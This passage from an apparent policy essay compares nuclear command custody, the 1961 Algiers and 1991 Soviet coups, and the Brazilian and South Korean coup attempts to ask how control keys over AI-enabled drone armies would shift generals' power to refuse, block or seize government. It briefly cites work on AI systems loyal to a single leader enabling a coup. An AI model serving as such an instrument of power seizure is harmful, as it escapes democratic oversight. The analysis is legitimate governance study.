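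Refusal further down would achieve little unless it were widespread. The Air Force groups its land-based missiles in squadrons of 50, each with five launch centres, and commands from any two centres are enough to fire the whole squadron. This rule lets a squadron fight on after losing three centres to an attack, but it also means that four crews must refuse to block a launch. If each crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the squadron would still fire 81 percent of the time (26 of the 32 possible combinations).

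In Britain only the prime minister can authorise a nuclear strike, but the weapons are on submarines and have no coded locks, and a submarine's crew has everything it needs to fire. Each prime minister writes a letter of instructions, which stays in a safe on board in case an attack destroys the government. When officials considered locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected to the suggestion that its officers might disobey. The Royal Air Force was hardly stricter, and until 1998 it had nuclear bombs that could be armed with a bicycle-lock key.

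No British submarine crew has ever tried to launch without authority, which suggests that professional discipline can provide much of the protection a lock would. This is encouraging for anyone who would trust senior officers with control of drones. But the evidence comes from one navy in a stable democracy, and nuclear missiles would have been of little use to a submarine captain who wanted to overthrow the government.

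Russia has three briefcase-sized consoles called Chegets, which belong to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Most of the informed sources that Sokolski and Tertrais consulted think any one of the three can launch a strike, while others think it takes all three and a commander of the strategic forces. Time reported in 1992 that President Boris Yeltsin's console worked only together with a second one. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov has written that real control always lay with the defence minister and the General Staff.

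The table sets out the powers in the three countries. The Russian row is the least certain, because the evidence is old and contradictory.

| Country | Who may order use | Could officers launch without that person? | Could officers block the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Very difficult, because of coded locks; submarine crews have also needed codes from outside since the 1990s | Not lawfully; in practice, the war room could fail to send it |
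| Russia | The president | Probably, through the General Staff | Probably, through the General Staff |
| Britain | The prime minister alone | Yes, if a submarine's crew acted together | In practice, the staff who relay it or the submarine's officers could |

American officers therefore have little power to commit nuclear forces and only an informal power to block their use. British crews have a good deal of both powers in practice, and the Russian General Staff may have even more. Wellerstein (2020) points out that, despite a long public argument, there has been little systematic study of whether one person should hold the authority to order nuclear use.

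### What an American officer's refusal is worth

Three episodes show what American officials thought they could do about a president they did not trust. The president did not order a strike in any of them.

The first came in August 1974, as President Nixon was about to resign. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. No written instruction has come to light. Schlesinger had no legal power to countermand the president, so an officer would have had to choose between obeying an order with a valid code and following Schlesinger's spoken instruction. Nixon could also have bypassed Schlesinger, because federal law runs the default chain of command through the defense secretary but lets the president create a different one (Brookings 2020). At best, the instruction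 would have delayed a launch by the length of a phone call, though that might have been enough if Nixon had been drunk.

In November 2017, when some senators were worried about President Trump's threats against North Korea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the authority to use nuclear weapons. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, testified that officers must refuse an illegal order, even a nuclear one. He said he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said the president could tell the defense secretary to give the order and, if that failed, replace the secretary or the commander. A few days later General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said publicly that he would tell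 the president if an order was illegal and then help find a legal option.

The duty to refuse gives an officer a stronger legal basis than Schlesinger had, but it is hard to use. Military lawyers review the strike options in advance, so an order to carry one out would not be obviously criminal. The officer would have to argue that the circumstances made it illegal, for instance because no attack was under way or imminent. An officer who got this wrong would have disobeyed a lawful command, and military law allows the death penalty for that in wartime.

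In January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the launch procedure with the war room's senior officers. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril*, he told them that the procedure had to include him and asked each one to confirm this. Milley did not claim a veto, and the chairman advises the president but is outside the chain of command. In a memo to Congress that September, as the Congressional Research Service notes, he made much the same point as Hyten, who had said that a commander gives advice and the president decides.

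Even so, a person on the call can slow the process or alert the vice-president. Milley's critics saw the meeting as a general inserting himself between an elected president and the forces. They had a point, since the officers might have waited for Milley in a real attack, when there would have been no time.

Together, the episodes suggest that informal refusal can delay an order, though it is unclear for how long, and that it is more effective against a sudden, unprovoked order than in a crisis where a strike seems plausible. As in an ordinary army, refusal is most effective near the top, where a few people in the war room could hold up the entire force.

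### Custody of the bomb during struggles for power

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. About a thousand miles to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, a French team was preparing a nuclear test. The technicians needed more time and had postponed it to 1 May, but de Gaulle ordered them to go ahead as soon as possible. Yves Rocard, one of the scientists behind the French bomb, recalled that Challe telephoned the test commander, General Jean Thiry, a fellow air force officer, and asked him not to set off his "little bomb" and to keep it for the rebels.

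Thiry gave Challe a vague answer and hesitated for about a day. Meanwhile, the general in charge of the Sahara had joined the rebels, and some of the troops at Reggan sympathised with them. The base sent an empty convoy under guard to the test tower, while an engineer carried the device's core there in a small Citroën. Thiry's team detonated the device just after six on the morning of 25 April. The coup had collapsed four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. The yield was around one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 the team had expected.

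Tertrais, who reconstructed these events for the collection, concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show the country and the world that he was still in charge, while Thiry was partly worried that the device might be seized. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, dismissed the story in 2008, but RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes the generals as people who might conceivably have obtained a nuclear device.

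If the rebels had got the device, it would have been of little military use. Its parts were in separate buildings, the machinery to assemble them was in a tower some 50 kilometres away, and the device was not built to be moved and fired elsewhere. It would have been valuable to Challe as a bargaining chip and a symbol. To seize it by force, the rebels would have had to send perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 soldiers into the desert, and they needed all their regiments to hold the cities on the coast. Thiry had more leverage than they did, because both sides needed his cooperation.

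During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong encouraged young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack officials across China. Wang Enmao commanded the troops in Xinjiang, which contains the Lop Nur nuclear test site. According to Mark Stokes in Sokolski and Tertrais, Wang threatened in February 1967 to take over the site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Tertrais writes more cautiously that Wang is believed to have made an indirect threat a couple of months earlier.

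Wang had troops near the site but did not hold China's warheads. A separate organisation, 22 Base, kept them in the neighbouring province of Qinghai and answered to the national defence science commission. Wang could have stopped the tests and embarrassed Mao, but he would not have gained a usable arsenal. He kept his post until Beijing replaced him in 1968. It is difficult to say how much the threat helped him stay, because he also commanded an army in a remote border region, which would have made any leader careful.

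A group led by Mao's nephew also tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and factions formed inside the main weapons factory. In March 1967 Beijing put the factory under martial law, and by 1969 it had begun to move the central warhead store to the mountains of Shaanxi, in the interior. Stokes describes a system in which 22 Base still kept most warheads there, away from the brigades that would fire them. A Chinese missile commander who turned against the party would therefore usually have had missiles without warheads.

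The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the case in which plotters came closest to controlling a working arsenal. On the afternoon of 18 August, the KGB cut every line to the Crimean villa where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. This made his Cheget, the briefcase for authorizing a nuclear launch, useless. The next day an officer collected it and flew it to Moscow. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours.

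The other two Chegets belonged to Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov, one of the plotters, and to the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. In Nikolai Sokov's account in Sokolski and Tertrais, the system was designed to survive the president's death, so when Gorbachev's console went silent, the other two gained full powers. Their holders could then raise the alert level and, if the warning system detected an attack, order retaliation. It is unclear whether they could have fired first. According to Sokov, only three officials had to collude: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff.

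Someone used these powers during the Soviet coup of August 1991. On the morning of 19 August, crews at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet far east, saw nuclear weapons loaded onto their planes and received envelopes with arming codes and targets. The alert eased after an hour. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, openly opposed the coup, but the order for the alert had come from above him and he could not prevent it.

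Elsewhere in the same book, Tertrais gives a more reassuring account, in which the chiefs of the three strategic services agreed to cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Tertrais is right, the service chiefs used a blocking power that no rule gave them. The Khabarovsk story, which Sokov heard from a navigator at the base, suggests that the block was incomplete or came late. A Russian investigation under the prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the briefcase had never been essential. The Moscow Times quotes him as finding that the top generals and the KGB had control. The American senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about this in Moscow on 2 September and, according to the National Security Archive (2021), was not reassured.

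The coup failed even though the plotters controlled the arsenal. Sokov thinks they raised the alert to warn the West not to interfere, and this may have worked. But in Moscow they needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament building through a crowd of civilians, and the assault never happened.

The Soviet break-up then showed that custody of nuclear weapons can matter even without the codes. In early 1992 General Mikhail Bashkirov, who commanded heavy bombers in Ukraine, refused an order to move them to Russia, and about half his division's officers swore allegiance to Ukraine. By May, the staff of two warhead stores had done the same. Ukraine held bombers and warheads but not the codes to arm them. Russian missile experts thought it could gain operational control within nine months. It never did, partly because of American pressure and the cost of maintaining an arsenal, but possession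 alone gave it something to bargain with until it gave up the weapons.

### How far the comparison carries over

Torges looks to nuclear command for safeguards that automated forces could copy, but it is a less reliable guide to how officers would behave. The fact that no officer has used custody of nuclear weapons to seize a government is weak evidence that officers with the keys to a robot army would behave as well, mainly because nuclear weapons are nearly useless for taking over a country. A general cannot use a missile to guard a television station or arrest a cabinet. The French rebels ran short of loyal regiments, and the Soviet plotters lacked troops who would attack a crowd. Armed drones and ground robots could have made up for both shortages.

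The second difference is how often the force is used. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a president can keep the codes in a briefcase and hold a conference before any use. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 averaged about 340 strikes a day. If each had needed a five-minute conference with the president, the conferences would have taken more than 28 hours a day. A ruler would have to give commanders standing permission, which pushes an automated army towards delegative control from the start. Daily use would also make the first steps of a coup harder to spot, because drones leaving their bases would be routine, while loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft causes alarm.

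Nuclear forces also still have people at the far end of the chain of command. At Khabarovsk, ground crews had to load the bombs and pilots had to be willing to fly. Governments have been reluctant to take people out of the chain. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its launch decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions. With drones, the pressure is toward removing people, so a senior officer's refusal or treason could matter more than it does in a nuclear force.

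Nuclear custodians have always been far outnumbered by ordinary troops. A government that lost control of a warhead store could surround it with infantry while the locks delayed the thieves from using the weapons. If AI-enabled weapons make up most of the army, locks on them would still delay anyone who seized them, but the government may have few troops to send.

The lesson of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt probably carries over best to AI-enabled forces, because it concerns communications more than bombs. Gorbachev had the highest-ranking nuclear console in the Soviet Union, but the KGB made it useless by cutting the lines to the house where he was staying. Within months, Gorbachev and then Yeltsin had moved the leader's bodyguards and the government's communications from the KGB to separate agencies. A ruler with the master key to a robot army would likewise depend on the people who guard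 the control room and run the communications link. If the system passes authority to the generals when the ruler can't be reached, they have a reason to cut off the ruler's communications.

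## When senior officers' refusal stops a ruler

Most of the officers in the nuclear cases never received the order they were worried about. Courts have found that presidents did seek senior officers' help in Brazil in 2022, to override an election, and in South Korea in 2024, to override parliament. Neither country had an automated army. In Brazil, the service chiefs' refusal was probably enough to stop the president. In South Korea, the top commanders sent their troops, and people well below them caused much of the delay.

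### What makes a refusal binding

Suppose a president orders a general to surround parliament with 500 armed drones before its members can vote, and the general refuses to sign the order. The refusal stops the president only if the drones cannot move without that signature, nobody can supply a substitute for it, and the president cannot replace the general with a more willing one before the vote. A general who does not recognise the order as unlawful has little reason to refuse it, and one who expects every other officer to obey may decide refusing is pointless.

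Automation makes it more likely that a president actually needs the general's signature. In a human army, the president can telephone a colonel directly, and if the colonel agrees, the battalion marches even if the general refuses. A drone that accepts only orders signed with the general's key will stay where it is. But if the general has already signed a permission that lasts a week, refusing to sign again during that week has no effect, and the general would need the power to halt the drones instead. Even a halt order may come too late. The Modern War Institute describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

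Whether a president can bypass a general who refuses an order depends on how the force is designed. In a human army, the president has to find other officers with soldiers, which takes time and risks a leak. In an automated army, the administrator would only have to issue a second certificate, and few people would notice. If no administrator can do this alone, the general's refusal is much harder to bypass than it would be today. The president may also have police or a separate guard force, which the general's key does not control.

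A ruler can replace a general who refuses orders more easily when the forces are machines. A new commander of a human army gets the title at once but still has to win over the staff and the unit commanders. In Seoul, parliament voted down martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it. That is very little time to bring a human command under a new general, but plenty to give a successor the certificate that machines require.

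Automation probably also makes an unlawful order harder to recognise. Soldiers outside a parliament can see legislators climbing the fence, while a general in a command centre may see only a shaded area on a map and a request to secure it. But generals usually know more of the plan than a private does, and they have lawyers on their staff.

The last condition, confidence that others will refuse, matters less when there are few keys. If an order needs every key, one holder can block it without anyone's help. But that holder faces the ruler's anger alone, while a soldier in a reluctant battalion has some safety in numbers.

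One key-holder's refusal can therefore stop far more force than one soldier's, but the ruler has fewer people to persuade, threaten or pick for loyalty. A president can have dinner with three key-holders, look into their debts and promise them ministries, but cannot do the same with 30,000 soldiers. Forethought's paper on coups describes AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. A leader with such systems would not need the key-holders' cooperation.

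### Brazil: two chiefs against one

President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to Lawfare, police later found the draft of a speech for use after a coup and a declaration of a state of emergency, which Bolsonaro had presented to the chiefs of the armed forces. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, told police they had rejected the plan. Baptista Junior said that Freire Gomes warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, and that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered his forces. Freire Gomes has described a milder warning, and Garnier denies supporting a coup.

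Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who oversaw the case, said the plan failed to advance because the army commander did not support it, Newsday reports. Moraes was not a neutral observer, since investigators say the plotters also meant to kill him, and the two chiefs had reason to describe their own conduct favourably. But the explanation fits the balance of forces, because the army has far more troops than the navy and Garnier could not have held the country against it.

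Bolsonaro could in principle have replaced Freire Gomes, as all three service chiefs had left together in 2021 during a dispute with him. But by December 2022 he had less than a month left in office, and a new army commander would still have needed the cooperation of the generals who ran the regional commands. The two chiefs who refused stopped the plan but did not make the approach public at the time. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in the capital.

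In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Garnier received 24 years, as Newsday reported, and three generals who had served in Bolsonaro's government, Walter Braga Netto, Augusto Heleno and Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, received 26, 21 and 19 years. Bolsonaro and the others denied the charges, according to Michigan Public's *Brazil's ex-President Bolsonaro sentenced to 27 years for coup plot* (2025). The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, thought the court was punishing thoughts rather than acts, and said that "no one can be punished for cogitation," according to GBH's *Brazilian Supreme Court panel sentences Bolsonaro to more than 27 years* (2025). In December the panel unanimously convicted five more people, including the retired general Mário Fernandes, according to Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025).

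If the chiefs' keys had decided the outcome, it would have depended on how Brazil had divided them. If each chief had held the keys to his own service's machines, Garnier could have committed the navy's without any marine's consent. The other two chiefs could have kept their own machines at home or sent them to fight his, but they could not have stopped him from deploying the navy's.

If the three chiefs had shared the keys to one joint force, a 2-of-3 or 3-of-3 rule would have blocked the order, because only Garnier supported it. A 1-of-3 rule would have let him carry it out. Under the 2-of-3 rule, Bolsonaro would have had to win over or replace either Freire Gomes or Baptista Junior, and a replacement would not have needed the regional generals' cooperation.

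### South Korea: commanders who sent their troops

South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, demand an end to martial law. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, the outcome depended on whether enough members could reach the chamber before soldiers or police stopped them.

Yoon has maintained that he only wanted to warn an opposition-controlled National Assembly. The Constitutional Court rejected this claim when it removed him from office in April 2025. According to the verdict, as translated in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), Yoon told the head of Army Special Warfare Command and others that the Assembly seemed to be short of a quorum, and that troops should break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The court credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance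 and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

Much of that passivity came from the middle of the chain of command. The special forces were to arrive by helicopter and needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight, and it puts the delay at 40 minutes. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reconstructs the helicopters' radio log, which shows them circling for only 12 minutes. Even counting from the colonel's first refusal at 10:46, the delay was about 25 minutes.

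The hold may still have mattered. After dropping the first troops, the helicopters went back for more, and soldiers at the base were slow to board. The second load landed at 1:14 a.m., about 12 minutes after the Assembly had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Without the hold, those soldiers would have landed around the time of the vote, if nothing else had changed. By then at least 280 special forces soldiers had gone to the Assembly, according to CFR, and legislative aides and other civilians had built barricades against them.

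Other officers objected on legal grounds. Won reports that the legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command and all six of her colleagues opposed an order to seize the election commission's servers. At the army's 1st Corps, a lieutenant colonel advised that the order to set up a joint headquarters with the police was illegal, and the corps stayed out while others sent troops. A legislator quoted by The Korea Times (2024) said no servers left the commission because soldiers "essentially refused orders." Troops did enter the commission, though, and according to the Constitutional Court they took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems.

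The senior commanders had been much more cooperative. On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five of them of playing key roles in an insurrection, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

| Commander | Post in December 2024 | Years in prison | Years prosecutors sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 | 30 |
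| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense Command | 15 | 30 |
| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence Command | 12 | 20 |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 10 | 25 |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Army Special Warfare Command | 9 | 20 |

Kwak is the hardest of the five to classify. He sent soldiers to the Assembly. Three days later, he said he had defied the defence minister's order to drag the members out because it was "clearly illegal", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But The Asia Business Daily reported that prosecutors said he had passed such orders from Yoon to the commander of his 707th special mission unit.

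Colonel Cho Seong-hyun's case shows that people can disagree sharply about whether an officer refused at all. Cho led a security group under Lee and testified that Lee had ordered him to pull out the members. He told his troops to wait on the far side of Seogang Bridge, and Won counts him among the hidden heroes of the night. The first special prosecutor judged his response passive or a refusal and took no action against him. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second team indicted him in August 2026 for sending units towards the Assembly with batons and not promptly withdrawing them. Cho's lawyers say he took the deployment for an unannounced drill and deliberately held back.

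A key would remove most of this ambiguity, since the log would show whether an officer had signed. That would help a court later, but it would make refusal more dangerous for the officer at the time. An officer who is stalling can tell the president that the helicopters are late, but a key-holder would have to say no or invent a technical fault.

If the operation in Seoul had used drones that needed only the commanders' keys, the first wave would almost certainly have arrived sooner, because all five commanders took part and drones would not have waited for reluctant soldiers to board. The drones might not have needed to enter the chamber, since holding the gates and walls for two hours could have kept the number of members inside below 151. Colonel Kim could still have delayed them if the software had required his clearance to cross the capital's airspace. Kwak's refusal, if it happened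 as he described it, would have mattered only if the system had required a new signature for the use of force inside the building. If it had required only a single broad permission to secure the Assembly, he would have consented before he heard the worst of the order.

The danger continued after the vote. Prosecutors say that Yoon told Lee to carry on because he could declare martial law a second or third time. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"* reports that at about 2:13 a.m. the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, asked Kwak whether troops could be redeployed. The soldiers were tired and had just backed down before a crowd, so they were poorly suited to another attempt, whereas an automated force could have gone back as soon as someone signed the order.

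Part of Yoon's plan did use unmanned aircraft. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun also received 23 years and Yeo ten, and the lower court had also sentenced the head of the Drone Operations Command. The flights went ahead, but this is weak evidence about automation, because a small secret operation with human pilots might have gone ahead too.

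In Yoon's main case, a court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading the insurrection, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in a related case, the first of his cases to reach that court, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

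### When officers abandon a ruler and take over

The Brazilian and South Korean commanders who held back did not then try to govern, but officers in authoritarian states often have. In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht (2019) identified 77 mass uprisings against nondemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014. They counted only protests that drew more than 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population, went beyond a single social group and generally lasted at least a week. They call a military takeover during such an uprising an "endgame coup".

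There were 22 of these coups, in 29 percent of the uprisings, and none of the attempts failed. Top officers took part in 18 of them, meaning that the plotters included the defence minister, the chief of staff or the head of a major branch, by Koehler and Albrecht's definition. By contrast, junior officers made 58 percent of the 475 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2018. They succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for top officers.

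These figures count takeovers per uprising. They do not give the share of refusals that ended in a takeover, but that share can be roughly estimated. If the top officers in all 18 cases had first refused to defend the ruler, and armies refused in all 77 uprisings, 23 percent of refusals would have ended with top officers in power. If armies refused in only half of the uprisings, the share would be about 47 percent. Some takeovers did not follow a refusal. In Myanmar in 1988, for example, the army killed several thousand demonstrators as it reasserted control.

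Koehler and Albrecht argue that in an endgame coup, top officers sacrifice the ruler to save the regime and their own place in it. In Egypt in 2011, the generals removed Hosni Mubarak and kept control of the transition. The risk of serious political instability was about six times as high after an endgame coup as after an ordinary one, and the risk of a marked loss of political freedom was about 2.5 times as high. These estimates are imprecise because this part of the analysis covered 17 endgame coups, only four of which led to serious instability.

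A refusal does not always lead to a military takeover. In January 2011, members of Tunisia's security establishment signalled to President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali that he could not stay. He fled, but the army did not seize power.

The pattern may change if the soldiers are machines. Junior officers and conscripts often do not want to shoot peaceful crowds, and Koehler and Albrecht note that an order to fire can threaten to split the army, which makes removing the ruler look like an easy way to avoid the split. A general with obedient drones does not have this worry, so some generals who would have abandoned a ruler for fear of mutiny might stay loyal.

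### When officers are entitled to refuse

Peter Feaver argued in *Armed Servants* (2003) that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers may know more about the risks of a war, but they have no special authority over how much risk the country should accept. In his view, they should advise, warn of the consequences and then carry out a lawful order even if they think it foolish, because otherwise the country could pursue only the policies its officers accept.

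Andrew Milburn, an American Marine officer, took the opposite side in *Breaking Ranks* (2010). He argued that officers are sometimes obliged to disobey even a legal order, if it is likely to gravely harm the country, the armed forces or the people under their command and no clear benefit outweighs the harm. In his view, officers, like doctors, are professionals with a moral duty of their own. Others who defend refusal on moral grounds add that a person remains responsible for a killing even if a superior ordered it.

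The harm Milburn's position could do depends on the number of keys. If a general in a human army refuses a lawful war on moral grounds, the general can resign and a deputy takes over. If the same general holds a key that the force cannot operate without, the refusal can block an elected government's decision. Voters can tolerate a leader's mistakes because they can remove the leader later, but a president who sends troops to stop a parliament from voting is attacking the means of correcting those mistakes. This leaves a gap in Feaver's principle, because the argument for obedience is much weaker in that case, even for someone who accepts everything Feaver says about foolish wars.

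Many legal systems take a narrower position, under which soldiers must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. In the best-known description of such an order, an Israeli court said in 1958 that it has a black flag flying above it. The case concerned border police who had shot dead dozens of Arab villagers returning home unaware of a new curfew. An advantage of this rule for a key-holder is that it leaves ordinary policy to civilians.

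Senior officers' refusal works better against massacres than against attacks on a constitution. Three days before Yoon declared martial law, Kim Yong-hyun assured Yeo that the president had the authority to do so and that there was "nothing illegal about it", according to The Korea Times (2025). As a South Korean judge explains in Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, the Constitutional Court later held that martial law requires an actual crisis beyond the power of the police, but it took 111 days and 114 pages to decide the case. Commanders had only minutes to judge whether their orders were legal.

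Still, the military lawyers in Won's account recognised the problem the same night, and Kwak says he did too once he heard the order to drag out the members. The district court found that Yeo also knew, from his meetings with Yoon and Kim. This suggests that key-holders need ready access to a lawyer who does not owe the post to the ruler. South Korean prosecutors have indicted the defence ministry's legal affairs director for failing to give the minister the advice he needed. Won defends a professional duty to resist, but accepts that lower-level officials should not normally question their orders and limits the duty to exceptional cases where an order clearly makes no sense.

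India's Emergency is a harder case because the government followed the legal forms, so an officer would have had trouble finding a manifestly unlawful order to refuse. On 25 June 1975, two weeks after a court had found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed declared an emergency on her advice, as the constitution allowed. The police made 900 arrests within 24 hours, and Gandhi later censored the press and postponed the national election. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that detainees could not ask a court to examine whether their detention was lawful.

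The opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan had appealed to the army and police to disobey illegal orders, and Gandhi feared a coup. *The Scylla and Charybdis of Duty Discharge* (Ramkumar, 2021) describes how the army chief, General T. N. Raina, sided with neither. When Gandhi asked for troops to help carry out the Emergency, Raina told his soldiers to keep away from politics. He then had army headquarters answer the defence ministry by invoking the Union War Book, a classified manual for mobilising the whole government for war. Following it would have meant pulling troops off tense borders, and the ministry rejected this as unnecessary for an internal emergency. This account of Raina's resistance rests largely on the recollection of a retired general who worked at headquarters at the time.

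Raina kept the army out of the Emergency without openly disobeying an elected government, but he did not stop the Emergency, because Gandhi had the police and did not need the army. It ended in March 1977, after she called an election and lost. Raina could offer to obey on the condition that the ministry accept an unguarded border, which it would not do. A general who controlled a drone force would find this method hard to copy, because a few hundred drones could patrol Delhi without leaving a border unguarded.

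## How the power to refuse becomes a standing political veto

General Raina kept India's army out of the Emergency and seems to have asked for nothing in return. Another general might have demanded concessions. Officers who make such demands often enough can end up with a veto over politics as a whole. Political scientists use the term tutelage for this arrangement, in which civilians hold office but govern within limits that the officers set.

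### From one refusal to a say in everything

Suppose a president wants to send 500 armed drones to control a general strike, but the drones accept only orders signed by one general. The general refuses, and the president has to settle with the strikers. The general may have been entirely right to refuse, but both of them now know that the president could not use the drones without the general's approval.

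When the next strike comes, the general agrees to sign but sets conditions. Some are reasonable, such as a written legal opinion or a ban on firing at people. Others serve the army's own interests, such as a larger budget or a promise to let the general choose the next holder of the key. That promise is worth more than the money because it prevents the president from simply waiting for a friendlier key-holder, and so protects the power to make such demands.

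After a general has refused a few orders, the president's staff start calling the general before they announce a policy, to avoid a public refusal. The general then rarely has to refuse anything, because the president no longer proposes what the general would reject. This makes a standing veto hard to detect from outside, since a lack of refusals may mean either that the officers are obedient or that the government avoids giving orders they would refuse.

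A general can gain many of the benefits of a coup by withholding a signature, at much less risk. A failed coup can end in prison or execution, and a successful one leaves the general responsible for problems such as food prices. Refusing to sign may not even be illegal, since the general can always cite a routine reason such as drone maintenance.

Permissions that expire after a few hours limit what a rebellious general can do, but they could speed up this escalation if generals are the ones who renew them. With a six-hour permission, the president would need the general's consent four times a day, and the general could add a condition each time.

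Milan Svolik's *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012) describes how Cuba went through much of this sequence with an ordinary army. After the dictator Gerardo Machado fell in 1933, Cuban governments relied on the army to put down unrest. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the size of the military budget and vetoed a bill that widened the army's role in rural education. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress complied because it expected a coup if it didn't, and the next president did not challenge the army. Batista had used the leverage he gained from the army's role in keeping order in a dispute over rural education.

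### Measuring the power of a signature

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure how much power a decision rule gives each person. If a president and three generals sign an order one after another in a random sequence, the person whose signature makes the order valid is decisive. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible sequences, 24 for four people, in which a person is decisive.

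Suppose a force can act only if the president and any one of three generals sign. The president signs first in a quarter of the orderings, and the general who signs second is then decisive. In the other orderings, at least one general has already signed by the president's turn, so the president is decisive. The president's index is therefore 3/4, and the three generals share the remaining 1/4 equally, at 1/12 each.

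| Signatures needed | President's index | Each general's index |
|---|---|---|
| President and any one general | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| President and any two generals | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| President and all three generals | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two generals, with or without the president | 0 | 1/3 |

If the force needs two generals to sign, the president is decisive only when signing third or fourth. If it needs all four people to sign, the last to sign is decisive, and each is equally likely to be last. In the bottom row, the president's signature never affects the outcome.

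The first three rows show how a safeguard against the president gives generals more bargaining power. If the force needs only one of the three generals, the president can go from one to the next, and a general who asks for too much loses the deal to a colleague who asks for less. If the force needs all three, each can hold out for concessions that reflect the value of the whole operation. Requiring all three is meant to stop a massacre, but it would give the generals the same leverage in a dispute over pensions.

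One flaw of the index is that it does not separate the power to block an order from the power to authorize one. Each of the four people, including the president, would have an index of 1/4 whether an order needed all four signatures or any two. But under the two-signature rule, two generals could send out the drones without the president, while under the four-signature rule, any one person could stop the drones from being sent.

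It also treats every ordering as equally likely, and so ignores what people want. If two of the generals would sign anything, a president who needs two signatures never has to bargain with the third. Replaceability matters at least as much. A president who can give a general's credential to someone else within ten minutes doesn't need that general, whatever the table shows. A general whose signature is essential has little to bargain with if the president rarely needs the force.

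### What rulers concede to the soldiers they need

Svolik's explanation of military influence starts with how often a ruler needs the army. In most dictatorships the police and secret services handle everyday repression, but they have too few people and too little equipment to stop an uprising of tens of thousands, so the ruler needs soldiers for that. Svolik calls this a moral hazard, meaning that the ruler has to give the army resources that it can then use for its own purposes. Soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to threaten the ruler, and they can demand privileges beyond what the job requires. Svolik compares the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies run to the bonuses that Roman emperors paid their guards.

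Svolik distinguishes three outcomes. In the first, the ruler keeps political control of the army, either because a large uprising is unlikely or because the ruler accepts the risk of one. Tunisia's presidents accepted the risk and kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When some of its members tried to attend the ruling party's congress in 1979, President Habib Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed the defence minister. The consequences became clear in 2011, when protests overwhelmed the police and the army chief, Rachid Ammar, defied orders to help them.

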